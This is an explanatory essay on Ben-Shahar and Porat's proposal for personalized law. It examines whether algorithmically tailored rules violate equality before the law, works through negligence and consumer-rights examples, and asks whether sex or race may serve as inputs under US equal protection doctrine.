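# Ariel Porat and Omri Ben-Shahar on Equality, Discrimination and Personalized Law

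## Personalized law and the charge that it treats people unequally

Personalized law is a legal proposal to replace uniform rules with rules that vary from person to person, based on data about each one. Its main authors are Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago who works on contracts and consumer protection, and Ariel Porat, a law professor and the president of Tel Aviv University. In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) imagine a legal system in which algorithms use large collections of personal data to tailor each person's rights and duties. Two drivers on the same road could face different speed limits, and two shoppers could have different periods in which to cancel the same purchase.

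Most law today is uniform. It gives the same duties and rights to everyone in the same outward situation. Those duties already vary with the situation. In *What Is Personalized Law?*, a post for a 2022 Oxford conference on the book, Ben-Shahar notes that drivers must take more care on a dark, rainy night and that sellers of dangerous products must give stronger warnings. But lawmakers seldom take into account who the driver or the buyer is. There are exceptions. Courts expect less care from children and more from doctors, and Finland scales traffic fines to the offender's income. Ben-Shahar and Porat want to turn such exceptions into a general method.

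### How a personal command comes about

A lawmaker must first say what the rule is for. Speed limits are meant to reduce accidents, but since a limit of zero would prevent every crash, someone must also decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, and state the decision precisely enough for a programmer to encode it. Ben-Shahar and Porat reserve this step for people, along with choosing the training data and correcting any bad patterns that turn up. Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, objects that lawmakers work out what they want partly by trying out ways to get it, and revise or drop their goals as they go. An algorithm that needs its goal fixed beforehand leaves little room for that.

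Next, an algorithm estimates how each person affects the goal. The method is modelled on motor insurance. Insurers gather records on many drivers, find the facts that tend to accompany claims, and price each policy accordingly. A licensing agency could do much the same. The facts about a person used in the estimate are the inputs. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, suggest many: age, gender, education, eyesight, hearing, reaction time, impulsiveness, past accidents, and even Facebook "likes", which researchers had used to predict intelligence. In the full-scale version of the scheme, each input changes the estimate only a little.

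Last, the estimate becomes a personal command, a rule for one person. Gillis (2024), in *Unstable Personalized Law*, separates this into two steps. A model first gives the individual a score, and the legal rule is then set according to that score. The person also has to learn what the rule is. The book opens with a day in the life of an invented couple, Abigail and David. In Ben-Shahar's retelling in a University of Chicago podcast interview, *Could personalizing laws make society more just?* (2022), they get into their car and a screen shows a speed limit for the driver, based perhaps on how well the driver slept, as recorded by a Fitbit.

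Suppose one driver has slow reactions, two past collisions and little experience of the city. On a given street, in given traffic, the algorithm might set that driver's limit at fifteen miles per hour. Another driver might get twenty, and a third, with quick reflexes and a clean record, twenty-five. These speeds come from the 2016 article, where the authors recommend a few coarse steps because courts and drivers could not easily cope with anything finer. The book's more radical version replaces the steps with a continuum on which each citizen has a place.

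### The "reasonable you"

A speed limit tells people in advance what to do, but much of accident law relies on a standard that a court applies after the harm has happened. Under the law of negligence, someone who injures another must pay compensation if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. The reasonable person is a legal fiction with ordinary abilities and prudence, and courts have long resisted adjusting it to the defendant. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man who had caused a fire asked for a more lenient standard because of his limited intelligence. The judges refused, saying that liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes later justified the uniform standard on practical grounds, arguing that nobody could measure a person's powers and limitations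 precisely enough to adjust it.

Ben-Shahar and Porat think data may remove the practical difficulty. They would replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable you", a standard of care built from information about the particular defendant. In their example, a sixty-five-year-old is driving at thirty-five miles per hour when a child runs into the street after a ball. A court today asks whether that speed was safe for an average driver, and if it was, the driver is not negligent. A court could instead ask about the average sixty-five-year-old, whose reactions are probably slower, and the answer might change. Because sixty-five-year-olds also differ from one another, Ben-Shahar and Porat would have the court consider the driver's own record, reflexes and habits, until the comparison group has shrunk to what they call a "pool of one".

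Much of their later argument about equality depends on the phrase "pool of one." A person in a pool of one is judged on their own combination of traits rather than on a group average. But the estimate of their risk is still statistical, because a court can learn how slow reflexes affect the risk of a crash only from the records of other people with slow reflexes.

Either risk or skill can raise a person's standard of care. A driver with poor eyesight creates more danger at any given speed and so must drive more slowly. Skill means how effectively a person can use a precaution. If a costly safety device works only in technically able hands, the "reasonable you" standard may require it of able drivers and excuse the rest. In the book's example, a skilled doctor would owe patients more care than a less skilled one. Porat and Ben-Shahar find risk easier to defend than skill as a basis for a higher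 standard in an important set of cases, on grounds of both efficiency and justice. A careful surgeon who carries a heavier legal duty than a mediocre colleague can object to being burdened for being good at the job, and a reckless driver can't make that objection.

### From inheritance law to law in general

The project began with a milder proposal. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Porat and the Chicago law professor Lior Strahilevitz wrote that "Law is impersonal" and proposed to change that for default rules, which apply only when people have not chosen something else. For instance, a default rule divides the estate when someone dies without a will. Studies of actual wills had found that men left about 80 percent of their estates to their widows, while women left about 40 percent to their widowers. Porat and Strahilevitz asked why the default should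 be the same for both, so sex was among the proposed inputs from the start. They also suggested finer rules drawing on wealth, health, occupation and even shopping habits, and admitted that sorting people by one visible trait such as sex was imprecise and could be morally problematic. They credited Ian Ayres, George Geis and Cass Sunstein with earlier versions of personalized defaults.

Anyone who dislikes a default can opt out of it, in this case by writing a will. In 2016 Ben-Shahar and Porat extended the idea to negligence law, which people cannot opt out of, and in 2019 to mandatory consumer protections. A seventy-two-hour period for cancelling a purchase, for example, may be too short for a confused borrower and longer than an experienced online shopper needs. In a conference talk that March, *Personalization of the Law*, Porat (2019) announced that a book was under way and advised lawmakers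 to start with the easiest cases. The book, published in 2021, went much further. It covers criminal sanctions, drug warnings and the minimum ages for driving and buying alcohol, and in it Ben-Shahar and Porat maintain that personalized rules can serve the goals of any law better than uniform ones.

Porat and Ben-Shahar recognize limits to personalized law. Ben-Shahar considers it poorly suited to public and constitutional law, where a right such as the vote has a value to society well beyond its value to the holder. Part III of their book covers equality, with one chapter on distributive justice and one on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. In 2024 the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* published a further article by the pair, on misinformation, in the same volume as Gillis's critique.

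### The charge

Statues of Justitia, the Roman goddess of justice, stand outside many courthouses wearing a blindfold. The blindfold signifies that the judge will decide the case without regard to who the parties are. Ben-Shahar and Porat propose instead that the law should take account of who people are.

An example from Porat's talk can be turned against the proposal. He asked the audience to picture himself and Ben-Shahar driving the same car in the same weather, with Ben-Shahar the more skillful driver. If their speed limits differ, a police officer may fine Porat for a speed at which Ben-Shahar drives lawfully. The fine is then explained by Porat's traits rather than anything he did on the road, and he cannot change some of those traits, such as his eyesight, reflexes or age. He also loses an ordinary way of checking whether the state is treating him fairly. Drivers who know that the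 posted limit binds everyone can tell when an officer singles someone out, but a driver with a private limit cannot compare it with his neighbor's. Ben-Shahar himself lists as an open question whether governments could use personal commands to pursue perverse policies by stealth.

The Oxford legal philosopher Timothy Endicott takes the objection further in *Law is Impersonal*, arguing that law governs a community through general rules. If each person had their own law, Endicott argues, there would be no law left, except perhaps one general norm giving force to the machine's commands. Endicott does not object to tailoring itself. In the book's opening story, David gets a parking ticket for $97, while a friend with a lower income paid $39 for one in the same neighborhood. Endicott points out that a basic fine, multiplied by about 2.5 for drivers in a higher income band, would produce the same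 result, and that such a scheme is a general rule, possibly a better one than a flat fine. Endicott rejects commands based only on an opaque calculation, because the people who receive them cannot learn the reasons for them. This criticism applies to the slogan "to each their own law" but not to many of the book's examples.

Ben-Shahar raises the problem himself in Verfassungsblog's *Personalized Law and Social Media* (2023), asking, "Shouldn't 'equal protection' be equal?" In the podcast he conceded that the system could crash if people came to see their treatment as systematic discrimination. He hopes that the same person would do worse under some rules and better under others, for example by facing a stricter duty of care but getting stronger consumer protection. Whether the burdens and benefits would even out is an empirical question that can't yet be tested, because nobody has run such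 a system.

### What "equality before the law" can mean

People who say that personalized law violates equality before the law may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

Critics who say personalized law treats people unequally may mean that everyone should live under the same rule. Personalized law does not meet that standard, and Ben-Shahar calls its rules "by design unequal". A defender could reply that the same algorithm applies to everyone, even though the results differ. This reply is good for a parking fine scaled to income, because drivers can read the formula and work out their own fines. It is much weaker for a speed limit that depends on hundreds of inputs, because no driver could trace their combined effect.

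Critics who say personalized law treats people unequally may mean that the law should treat like cases alike. On this view, equality permits, and may require, different treatment when people differ in ways relevant to a rule's purpose. Two equally dangerous drivers should have the same speed limit, and a more dangerous driver should have a lower one. Ben-Shahar and Porat use this conception of equality to defend personalized law. Their defense depends on accurate predictions, because a model that gives different scores to two equally safe drivers treats like cases differently. Gillis adds that if the predictions are unstable over time, the legal rules based on them will be too.

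Or they may mean that the state should not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait, such as sex or race, that the law forbids or restricts as a ground for doing so. This version is less demanding than the other two, but it has the most developed body of law behind it. It allows a lawmaker to vary speed limits by driving record but not by race. American courts call race a suspect classification and review laws that sort people by it with special strictness. They apply a somewhat milder test to laws that sort people by sex.

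Discrimination law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. An example would be a state giving men a lower speed limit than women with identical driving records because they are men. Disparate impact means that a rule affects a protected group worse even though it does not mention that group. Suppose the algorithm receives each driver's postcode but no information about race, and the postcodes with the lowest limits are mostly Black neighborhoods. Black drivers would then get lower limits on average, even though no official had classified anyone by race. The postcode would be serving as a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic.

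Ben-Shahar said in the podcast that keeping race out of an algorithm is easy, but preventing a disparate impact is very hard because "everything in America is correlated with race". Deleting race from a database therefore addresses discrimination that uses race directly, but may do nothing to reduce disparate impact.

The dispute centers on three questions. The first is whether uniform rules treat people equally or, as Ben-Shahar and Porat contend, impose unequal burdens that their uniformity hides. The second is whether a lawmaker may use sex or race as one input among many, as they believe the US Constitution allows. The third is whether the data can be trusted, given that past discrimination helped produce them.

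## The claim that uniform law is itself unequal

Ben-Shahar and Porat answer the charge that personalized law is unequal by making the same charge against existing law. In *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, the seventh chapter of their book, they maintain that nothing in personalized law violates equality before the law. Distributive justice concerns how a society shares out benefits and burdens, and the chapter considers two common grounds for doing so, desert and need. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that if what people deserve or need depends on facts about them, a just legal system should treat them differently, in proportion to those facts.

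The principle behind this claim is widely shared. In *The Law between Singularity and Equality*, their introduction to a Berlin conference on the subject, Busch and Hellgardt (2026) write that the law must treat equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally. Ben-Shahar quotes the American judge Felix Frankfurter: "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". It is hard to decide which differences are relevant. Eyesight is relevant to a speed limit, because the limit exists to prevent accidents. But nobody deserves poor eyesight, so a difference can be relevant to a rule's purpose without bearing on what a person deserves.

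### Equal rules, unequal burdens

Ben-Shahar likes to illustrate the argument with a line from the French novelist Anatole France, which he quoted in the University of Chicago podcast. France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread. A rich person gives up nothing by obeying such a law. Ben-Shahar concludes that equal treatment does not produce equal burdens and equal rights do not produce equal benefits.

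Consumer law is his main example of unequal benefits. Legislators design protections for weak buyers but give them to everybody, and educated and affluent buyers use them more. In the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), he says, "Uniformity and equality under the law is a myth". Enforcement adds differences that no legislator intended. For example, police officers decide which drivers to stop, even when the same speed limit applies to all of them.

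The parking fines in the book's opening story show how a personal rule might even out a burden. Ben-Shahar says that in a system like Finland's, an offense might cost half a day's pay. At that rate, David's $97 fine would imply earnings of $194 a day, and his friend's $39 fine earnings of $78. The burdens would be only roughly equal, since losing half a day's pay hurts more when a person has no savings, but a flat fine would make them less equal.

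These examples show that a uniform rule can burden people very unequally, but not that the remedy must be a separate rule for each person. A city could meet Anatole France's complaint with an exception for anyone who has nowhere else to sleep. Fines are also an unusually easy case, because income alone largely predicts how much a fine will hurt.

### Skill and risk: a worked example

A numerical example in Ben-Shahar and Porat's 2016 article on negligence is a harder test of the claim. Suppose an accident would cost its victim $100. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22 percent chance of an accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves a 10 percent chance, and high care costs $26 and leaves a 2 percent chance. The cost of care plus the expected harm is $28 for low care, $26 for medium care and $28 for high care, so a court that must choose one standard for everyone should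 require medium care.

Now suppose people differ in skill. Any level of care costs the skilled half the average amount and the unskilled one and a half times the average. Under the uniform standard, the skilled spend $8 and the unskilled $24. The total is lowest when the skilled spend $13 on high care and the unskilled spend $9 on low care. Personal standards shrink the gap in spending from $16 to $4, with the skilled now spending more. If the groups are equal in size, the average total falls from $26 to $23.

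When people differ in riskiness, personal standards have the opposite effect on the gap. Care now costs everyone the same, but at each level of care, safe people are half as likely as the average person to cause an accident, and risky people are one and a half times as likely. Under the uniform standard, both groups spend $16. Total cost is lowest when safe people spend $6 and risky people spend $26. The average total again falls to $23, but personal standards create a $20 gap between the groups.

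| | Cost of care: uniform standard | Cost of care: personal standards | Chance of accident: uniform standard | Chance of accident: personal standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | $8 | $13 | 10% | 2% |
| Unskilled | $24 | $9 | 10% | 22% |
| Safe | $16 | $6 | 5% | 11% |
| Risky | $16 | $26 | 15% | 3% |

The last two columns concern the potential victims. Where people differ in skill, personal standards make the costs of care more equal but make some people far more dangerous than others, and the average chance of an accident rises from 10 to 12 percent. Where people differ in riskiness, personal standards make the costs of care less equal and the dangers slightly more equal, and the average chance falls to 7 percent. Whether the uniform standard is the unequal one depends on whether one compares the people who must take care or their potential victims.

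Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that they cannot promise victims more safety overall. They mention a partial scheme that would raise the standard for the skilled and the risky and leave everyone else at medium care. On their figures, this would cut the average chance of an accident to 6 percent in the skill example and 4 percent in the risk example. It would also give up part of the savings, since the average total cost would be $24.50 and $25, respectively, instead of $23.

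The savings are also smaller if people can adjust their own level of care. Under the uniform standard, an unskilled person who takes low care ordinarily owes compensation for all the harm that follows. That brings the expected cost of low care to $31, so spending $24 on medium care is cheaper. If courts charged only for the extra harm caused by falling short of the standard, low care would cost the person $21 in all, and many would choose it. Ben-Shahar and Porat call this adjustment self-personalization and accept that it weakens the case for change.

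### Which gaps are fair

Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that a heavier duty for naturally skilled people helps offset an unfair distribution of talent. But they concede that distributive justice does not support making people spend more than others because they were born with traits that make them dangerous, especially if such people also tend to be poorer. This concession matters for their larger argument because many of the inputs to a personal speed limit, such as eyesight and reaction time, are traits of this kind. Equality among drivers therefore favors the uniform rule in the proposal's best-known example.

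Ben-Shahar and Porat also defend the lower speed limit on grounds of corrective justice, which concerns what a person who causes harm owes the person harmed. They argue that anyone who creates above-average danger owes potential victims above-average care, and that a uniform standard wrongly leaves some victims more exposed than others. This is a serious argument, and most people would accept it for a driver who can barely see. But it justifies the personal rule by what pedestrians are owed, and a driver with naturally slow reactions still bears a burden that other drivers do not.

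Effort is a further complication, because people who have worked to become safer seem to deserve a lighter duty, while people who have worked to become skilled seem not to deserve a heavier one. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that a heavier duty for acquired skill might still be defensible, since skilled people tend to be better off and to have had more help from society, so the extra duty may improve the overall distribution. But this is only true on average. A surgeon who grew up poor would carry a heavier duty because surgeons as a group have been fortunate, which fits badly with the promise to judge each person as a "pool of one". Lawmakers could also take family background into account, but they would then be using accident law for redistribution, which is the tax system's job.

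### Who pays for a uniform consumer right

In their 2019 work on consumer protection, Ben-Shahar and Porat point to a cross-subsidy within uniform rules. When every buyer pays the same price for a legal right that some use more than others, the light users pay part of the heavy users' costs.

In their example, a moderate right, such as the right to cancel a purchase, is worth $8 to buyer A but costs the seller $10 because A uses it often. It is worth $6 to buyer B and costs the seller $2. A competitive seller who must charge both the same amount adds $6 to the price, so B covers $4 of the cost of A's right. Each buyer also gains $1 from the product itself, which leaves A ahead by $3 and B by $1.

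Suppose the law instead gives each buyer the level of protection that is worth the most to that buyer after its cost, and lets the seller price it accordingly. A gets no right to cancel and pays nothing for one. B gets a stronger right, worth $10, and pays its cost of $4. A is worse off, because A's total gain falls from $3 to $1, but B's rises from $1 to $7, so their combined gain rises by $4.

Ben-Shahar and Porat say that whether this is fair depends on who A is. If A is a less educated buyer who more often needs to back out of purchases, the uniform rule was moving money from the strong to the weak, and personalization stops it. But A may instead be a shrewd shopper who knows how to exploit return policies, in which case B was subsidizing someone better placed. Their clearer example of an unfair subsidy is sellers' liability for injuries. High earners lose more wages when they are hurt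 and so collect more compensation, but they pay the same price for the product. Ben-Shahar and Porat conclude that personalization can defeat the aim of protecting weak consumers. They mainly blame personalized prices, because giving weak consumers extra rights while charging everyone the same price would increase the subsidy to them.

Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, considers the subsidy a merit of uniform rules. Sophisticated buyers have to accept protections they don't need, and this gives all consumers joint market power and the same average terms. If sophisticated buyers leave the pool, vulnerable buyers face higher prices or weaker rights. The state could compensate them through taxes and benefits, but Hellgardt objects that this would turn market participants into recipients of charity. The argument assumes that vulnerable buyers receive the subsidy.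 Ben-Shahar and Porat leave that open, and the answer probably differs from one right to another.

The example also exposes a tension in the case for personalized law. Buyer A values the protection more than B does but gets none, because it costs more than it is worth to A. In the book and in later talks, Porat and Ben-Shahar say that consumer protections should go to the people who need them most. A law that followed need might give A the strongest right.

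### What the precision is for

In *The Precision Benefit*, the third chapter of their book, Ben-Shahar and Porat claim that personal rules serve the law's goals better, without exception: "Any goals, of any law." They compare personal rules to custom-made shoes, which fit better than shoes made in a single size.

Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, thinks this avoids the main question. In *Why Personalized Law?* (2022), he argues that precision is a distraction and that the best justification for the project is welfarism, the view that laws should be judged by their effects on people's well-being. Utilitarianism, its most familiar form, aims to maximize total well-being. He thinks personalized law and welfarism fit together naturally because both start from the individual. But he considers welfarism a highly problematic social philosophy, and thinks a state that pursued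 it uncompromisingly with this technology would end in "a totalitarian dystopia". He would give personalized law a limited role and have governments concentrate on the personalization that powerful companies already practice.

The worked examples support much of Eidenmueller's diagnosis. In both, Ben-Shahar and Porat find the rule with the lowest total cost or the highest total gain, and only then ask whether the result is fair. The income-based fine is harder to fit into his account. Someone who cares nothing for total welfare could still support it because they think people who commit the same offense deserve equally heavy punishments. Personalized law can therefore serve other values, but a legislature would still have to choose them, however precise the law became.

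### The case for general rules

Endicott had already pointed out that a fine scaled to income is a general rule, and he makes the same point about taxes. A poll tax takes the same sum from everyone, while the British income tax varies with income, allowances and pension contributions. Endicott thinks the income tax is far better, and it is still ordinary law. He contrasts it with a tax bill that an algorithm computes by using a person's spending and other behavior to estimate what they can afford. Such a bill might track ability to pay more closely, but Endicott calls it arbitrary because it would rest only on "the unregulated say-so of the machine".

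Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, call government arbitrary when it does not respond to the reasons on which it ought to act. A general rule protects against this because it gives officials a reason to cite beyond their own will. Endicott and Yeung admit that general rules are arbitrary in another way, since the lines they draw could as well lie elsewhere. A fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers gives the police a clear test, but some people below the limit are dangerous and some above it are not.

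Personalized rules have the same problem if they come in steps. In the 2016 example, the court should lower the standard from medium to low once a person's cost of care is more than 20 percent above average. Two people whose costs are 19 and 21 percent above average would then face different duties, though they are almost alike. A continuous scale would remove the step, but people would find the rule harder to predict.

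Endicott and Yeung do not object in principle to a machine that assesses learner drivers, or to one that replaces the alcohol limit by judging from a person's driving whether that person is impaired. They object when personalization would take away responsibility that people or governments ought to have. For example, a person makes a decision by writing a will, but would decide nothing if the state divided the estate according to a computer's estimate of what they would have liked. Endicott and Yeung also reject the premise of Porat and Strahilevitz's personalized inheritance rules, that succession law exists to satisfy the dead person's preferences. In their view, the law may properly aim to provide for children or keep a family in its home.

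Endicott and Yeung say that governments need the same capacity to act for reasons, and they think it would disappear if a machine's predictions replaced the judgments of courts. Ben-Shahar replies to worries of this sort that algorithms are easier to inspect than people. A driver could learn exactly which factors produced a personal limit, whereas a police officer's prejudice is very hard to prove. Endicott and Yeung answer that explaining how a program reached its output does not give a reason for the output. This seems too strong for a simple case, since "Your limit is lower because you have had two collisions" is a reason, and the driver can dispute it. Their objection has more force when hundreds of inputs each shift the limit a little, because then no short statement of that kind would be true.

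In *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands*, Ben-Shahar (2026) has since asked whether lawmakers can quantify a rule's goals in advance, as personalized law requires, and whether they should.

Critics also object to the comparison with medicine. Endicott notes that a doctor treats one patient, while law orders the life of a community and often requires people to act alike. Drivers must all use the same side of the road, for example, and Ben-Shahar and Porat agree. Haim V. Levy adds that doctors owe their patients professional duties that have no equivalent in lawmaking. The comparison is reasonable for a drug warning or a cancellation right, which is meant to benefit the recipient, but misleading for a personal speed limit, which restricts one person mostly to protect others.

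Levy understands the rule of law as a commitment to generality, transparency, the ability to contest decisions and public justification, and argues that efficiency gains cannot make up for losing these. He would confine personalized law to narrow areas with strict safeguards. He also suspects that automation will erode the differences in human behavior that personal rules depend on. For instance, if cars drive themselves, there will be little point in measuring their owners' reflexes.

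Busch and Hellgardt give privacy as a further reason for rules that ignore relevant facts about a person's life. They read the blindfold on the statue of Justice as a symbol of freedom as well as equality.

### The rights that would stay uniform

Ben-Shahar and Porat accept part of the case for generality. In a passage that Endicott quotes, they warn against personalizing rights where "equal participation by people is critical for a democracy". Eidenmueller lists voting rights among the things that Ben-Shahar and Porat think the law could personalize, but their book discusses this as a thought experiment, in which they imagine a "personalized constitution" that gives weaker voting rights to people who care little about voting.

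They are also cautious about some private rights. Ben-Shahar thinks laws on reputation, family life and mental health are hard to personalize, because the information is sensitive and difficult to verify. In 2019 he and Porat rejected cutting anyone's consumer protection below the minimum that society's moral values require. But they would let the law relax the right to decent housing for a hypothetical well-off law student who prefers a substandard apartment in order to save for a trip to Europe, especially if the student got a right to leave at any time in exchange.

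Ben-Shahar and Porat exempt voting from personalization, so they accept that Frankfurter's maxim has limits. Young people mature at different rates, and maturity is clearly relevant to voting well. Endicott and Yeung still defend a single voting age, because it expresses a community's refusal to rank its members' judgment. Endicott argues that Ben-Shahar and Porat's agreement about voting conclusively refutes radical personalization as a general strategy. It does refute the claim that personal rules serve any goal of any law, but it leaves personal speed limits standing, because a driver's limit expresses much less about that driver's standing as a citizen.

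Much of the original disagreement is therefore resolved. Endicott supports fines scaled to income, he and Yeung would let machines judge driving ability, and Ben-Shahar and Porat would keep voting rules uniform. The two sides still disagree about commands that an algorithm builds from many inputs and imposes on people who cannot trace the reasons, and they have no agreed test for when a rule has enough public value to stay uniform. Ben-Shahar and Porat see such value in the vote. Hellgardt sees it in the ordinary category of "consumer", and a driver who relies on the posted speed limit to judge whether the police are being fair might see it in that limit.

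## Sex and race as inputs to a personal rule

Porat's first proposal for personalized law explicitly used sex as an input. His 2014 article with Strahilevitz on default rules opened with the example of separate inheritance defaults for men and women. They cited research finding that 55 percent of married fathers, but only 34 percent of married mothers, left all their property to their spouse. One explanation is that widowers remarry more often than widows, so a mother has more reason to fear that her estate will end up with the children of a second marriage. In his 2019 talk, Porat asked why there should be only two defaults and mentioned that Muslims, Jews and Christians might have different ones, which would make religion, a protected characteristic like sex, another input.

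The figures support a sex-based default only weakly. They come from people who wrote wills, but the default applies to people who did not, who tend to be poorer and die younger. Porat and Strahilevitz assume the two groups want similar things and say someone should test this. Even if the assumption holds, a rule that gave a father's whole estate to his widow would be wrong for 45 percent of fathers.

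### The stereotyping objection

Porat and Strahilevitz expected critics to say that such rules stereotype people. They reply that every default relies on statistics, since even a uniform inheritance rule assigns each person average preferences, and that the average of the whole population is a worse guide than the average of a smaller group. But they take seriously the complaint that a law giving most of a mother's estate to her children, and most of a father's to his widow, could strengthen the belief that mothers care more about their children than fathers do.

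Porat and Strahilevitz work out their answer with a different example, surnames at marriage. They reject a default that would change every bride's surname to her husband's, even though most American brides make that change and the default would save paperwork. They agree with the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens that it would reinforce an unequal custom, and that women's preferences may be a product of that custom.

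Porat and Strahilevitz are more favorable to a default that combines sex with many other facts. In the surveys they cite, 10 percent of married women overall kept their names, compared with 20 percent of Harvard alumnae and 29 percent of brides in recent *New York Times* wedding announcements. They then imagine a much sharper difference, in which white women who left college early, shop at Wal-Mart and marry similar men take their husband's name 98 percent of the time, while Asian American women who have a master's degree in education, take yoga classes and subscribe to *Vegetarian Times* do so 7 percent of the time. They ask what would be wrong with automatically changing the first group's names but not the second group's.

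Porat and Ben-Shahar suggest that the law's discomfort with race and sex may ease when a rule mixes them with many less sensitive inputs. They also warn that omitting race and sex altogether "leaves a great deal of predictive power on the table". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if race and sex add that much predictive power, they have a large influence on the rule despite the other inputs.

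### How strictly American courts review sex and race

American courts uphold most laws that treat people differently if the government has a rational reason. A lower speed limit for trucks easily passes this test. Laws that classify people by race get strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and prove that it needs the classification to achieve it. Laws that classify people by sex get an intermediate test, under which the classification must be substantially related to an important government interest.

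Clarke (2025), in *Scrutinizing Sex*, stresses that courts apply these tests in two stages. They ask whether a law classifies people by race or sex, and only then whether the government can justify doing so. Courts ask the first question even when a law is well intended or is said to burden all groups equally. Defenders of personalized law could therefore argue either that an algorithm with many inputs does not classify people by sex or race, or that it does but the classification is justified.

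### The argument for a pool of one

In *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law*, their 2019 article on consumer protection, Ben-Shahar and Porat listed how to avoid prohibited discrimination among the "deep and troubling questions" they had not yet answered. They later defended the use of sex and race as inputs in *Personalized Law and Equal Protection*, the eighth chapter of their book.

An ordinary discriminatory law treats everyone in a class the same way. Oklahoma, for example, once barred all men under twenty-one from buying a certain kind of beer. Personalized law would base each person's rule on many facts about that person. Ben-Shahar says that these would mostly be things like income, employment, personality and past behavior, which raise far fewer constitutional problems, and that each would carry only marginal weight. Two men with different histories would then get different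 rules, and a man and a woman could get the same one.

Ben-Shahar and Porat conclude that a personalized law may take sex into account because it does not single out men or women for uniform treatment. They apply the same reasoning to race. Each person gets a rule that nobody else need share. They argue in the chapter that this scheme is compatible with the limits set in the Supreme Court's landmark sex and race cases, and with the Court's narrow permission for some classifications. In the University of Chicago Law School's article on the book, Ben-Shahar adds that using many data points would reduce the effect of any one of them.

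The argument is right that there is a real difference between personalized law and the cruder laws that courts have struck down. But it relies on the assumption that sex and race will carry little weight once the algorithm has enough other information.

### Beer in Oklahoma

The US Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976) is a good test of the argument because it concerned a statistical difference between the sexes that was large and probably real. Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2 percent alcohol at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one. The state said it wanted to reduce drunk driving. Its best evidence was that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged eighteen to twenty for that offense, and 0.18 percent of women of the same age.

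In *Craig v. Boren*, the Supreme Court agreed that traffic safety was important but held that sex predicted drunk driving too poorly to justify banning beer sales to young men. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Decisions & Women's Rights* describes the Court's standard as a compromise between ordinary and strict scrutiny. Young men were eleven times as likely as young women to be arrested for drunk driving, but only two in a hundred had been arrested, and the law applied to all of them. Justice William Brennan, in the opinion excerpted in Milestone Documents' *Craig v. Boren*, granted that the disparity was "not trivial in a statistical sense" but called the fit between maleness and drunk driving "unduly tenuous". The law also banned only sales to young men, so they could still drink beer that a young woman had bought. More broadly, Brennan wrote that proving sociological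 propositions by statistics was "a dubious business", in tension with the philosophy behind equal protection.

Ben-Shahar has proposed personal ages for buying alcohol, based on a safety score. Suppose Oklahoma had allowed beer sales to anyone between eighteen and twenty whose estimated chance of a drunk-driving arrest was below 1 percent. If sex were the only input, the rule would reproduce the law that the Court struck down, because the estimated chance would be 0.18 percent for every woman and 2 percent for every man.

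The estimate can also take into account each person's record of driving and alcohol offenses. Suppose a typical record leaves the estimate unchanged, a good one cuts it to a quarter, and a bad one multiplies it by six.

| Record | Woman's estimated risk | Man's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.045%: may buy | 0.5%: may buy |
| Typical | 0.18%: may buy | 2%: may not buy |
| Bad | 1.08%: may not buy | 12%: may not buy |

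This law is better than Oklahoma's because it lets careful young men buy beer and stops reckless young women from buying it. But a man with a typical record still cannot buy beer, while a woman with the same record can. He could fairly say that the state has refused him because he is a man, and the fact that other men can buy beer would not help him.

More inputs might shrink this effect. Young men may be arrested more often mainly because they drive more, drive later at night and take more risks. If the algorithm included these factors, being male might raise a person's estimate by only a tenth. Most men would then get the same answer as a woman with the same history. But a man whose history would give a woman an estimate of 0.95 percent would get 1.045 percent and still be refused. If the law used a continuous scale instead of a cutoff, sex would change every man's buying age slightly,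 perhaps by a few weeks.

The state would also have to explain why it needed sex as an input at all. If sex still has a large effect after the algorithm has considered everything else, its weight is not marginal, and the rule begins to look like Oklahoma's. If the effect is tiny, leaving sex out would reduce accuracy very little. There may be a middle range in which sex adds enough accuracy to justify its use without dominating the result, and the intermediate test might tolerate that. But Ben-Shahar and Porat would have to show that a particular rule falls within that range, and the number of inputs isn't enough to show it.

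In their 2016 article, Ben-Shahar and Porat point to an alternative when they distinguish general statistics about attributes such as age and gender from information about the individual, gathered through physical and psychological tests or from past behavior. If a state can measure a driver's reaction time, it has less reason to estimate it from the driver's sex.

### Whether more data makes a judgment individual

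The phrase "pool of one" suggests that with enough data the law stops generalizing. In *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, Coglianese is sympathetic to this ambition. General rules cover some people they should exempt and miss others they should cover, and Coglianese thinks machine learning could let governments rely more on precise individual determinations. The gain could be large for a law like Oklahoma's, which denied beer to many men who posed no danger.

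Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, is more skeptical. Drawing on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, Mayson argues that all rules must generalize, and that personalized law changes what they generalize about. An ordinary speed limit prescribes conduct, such as driving no faster than thirty miles per hour. A personal speed limit serves a rule that prescribes an outcome, such as creating no more than a certain risk, and the state works out in advance how fast each driver may go under that rule. Mayson also warns that such outcome rules are likely to affect racial groups unequally.

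On this account, a personal speed limit of twenty miles per hour still rests on a generalization that people with this driver's traits are dangerous above that speed, and this driver may be an exception. A uniform limit can also be wrong about a driver, but it isn't presented as a judgment of that driver.

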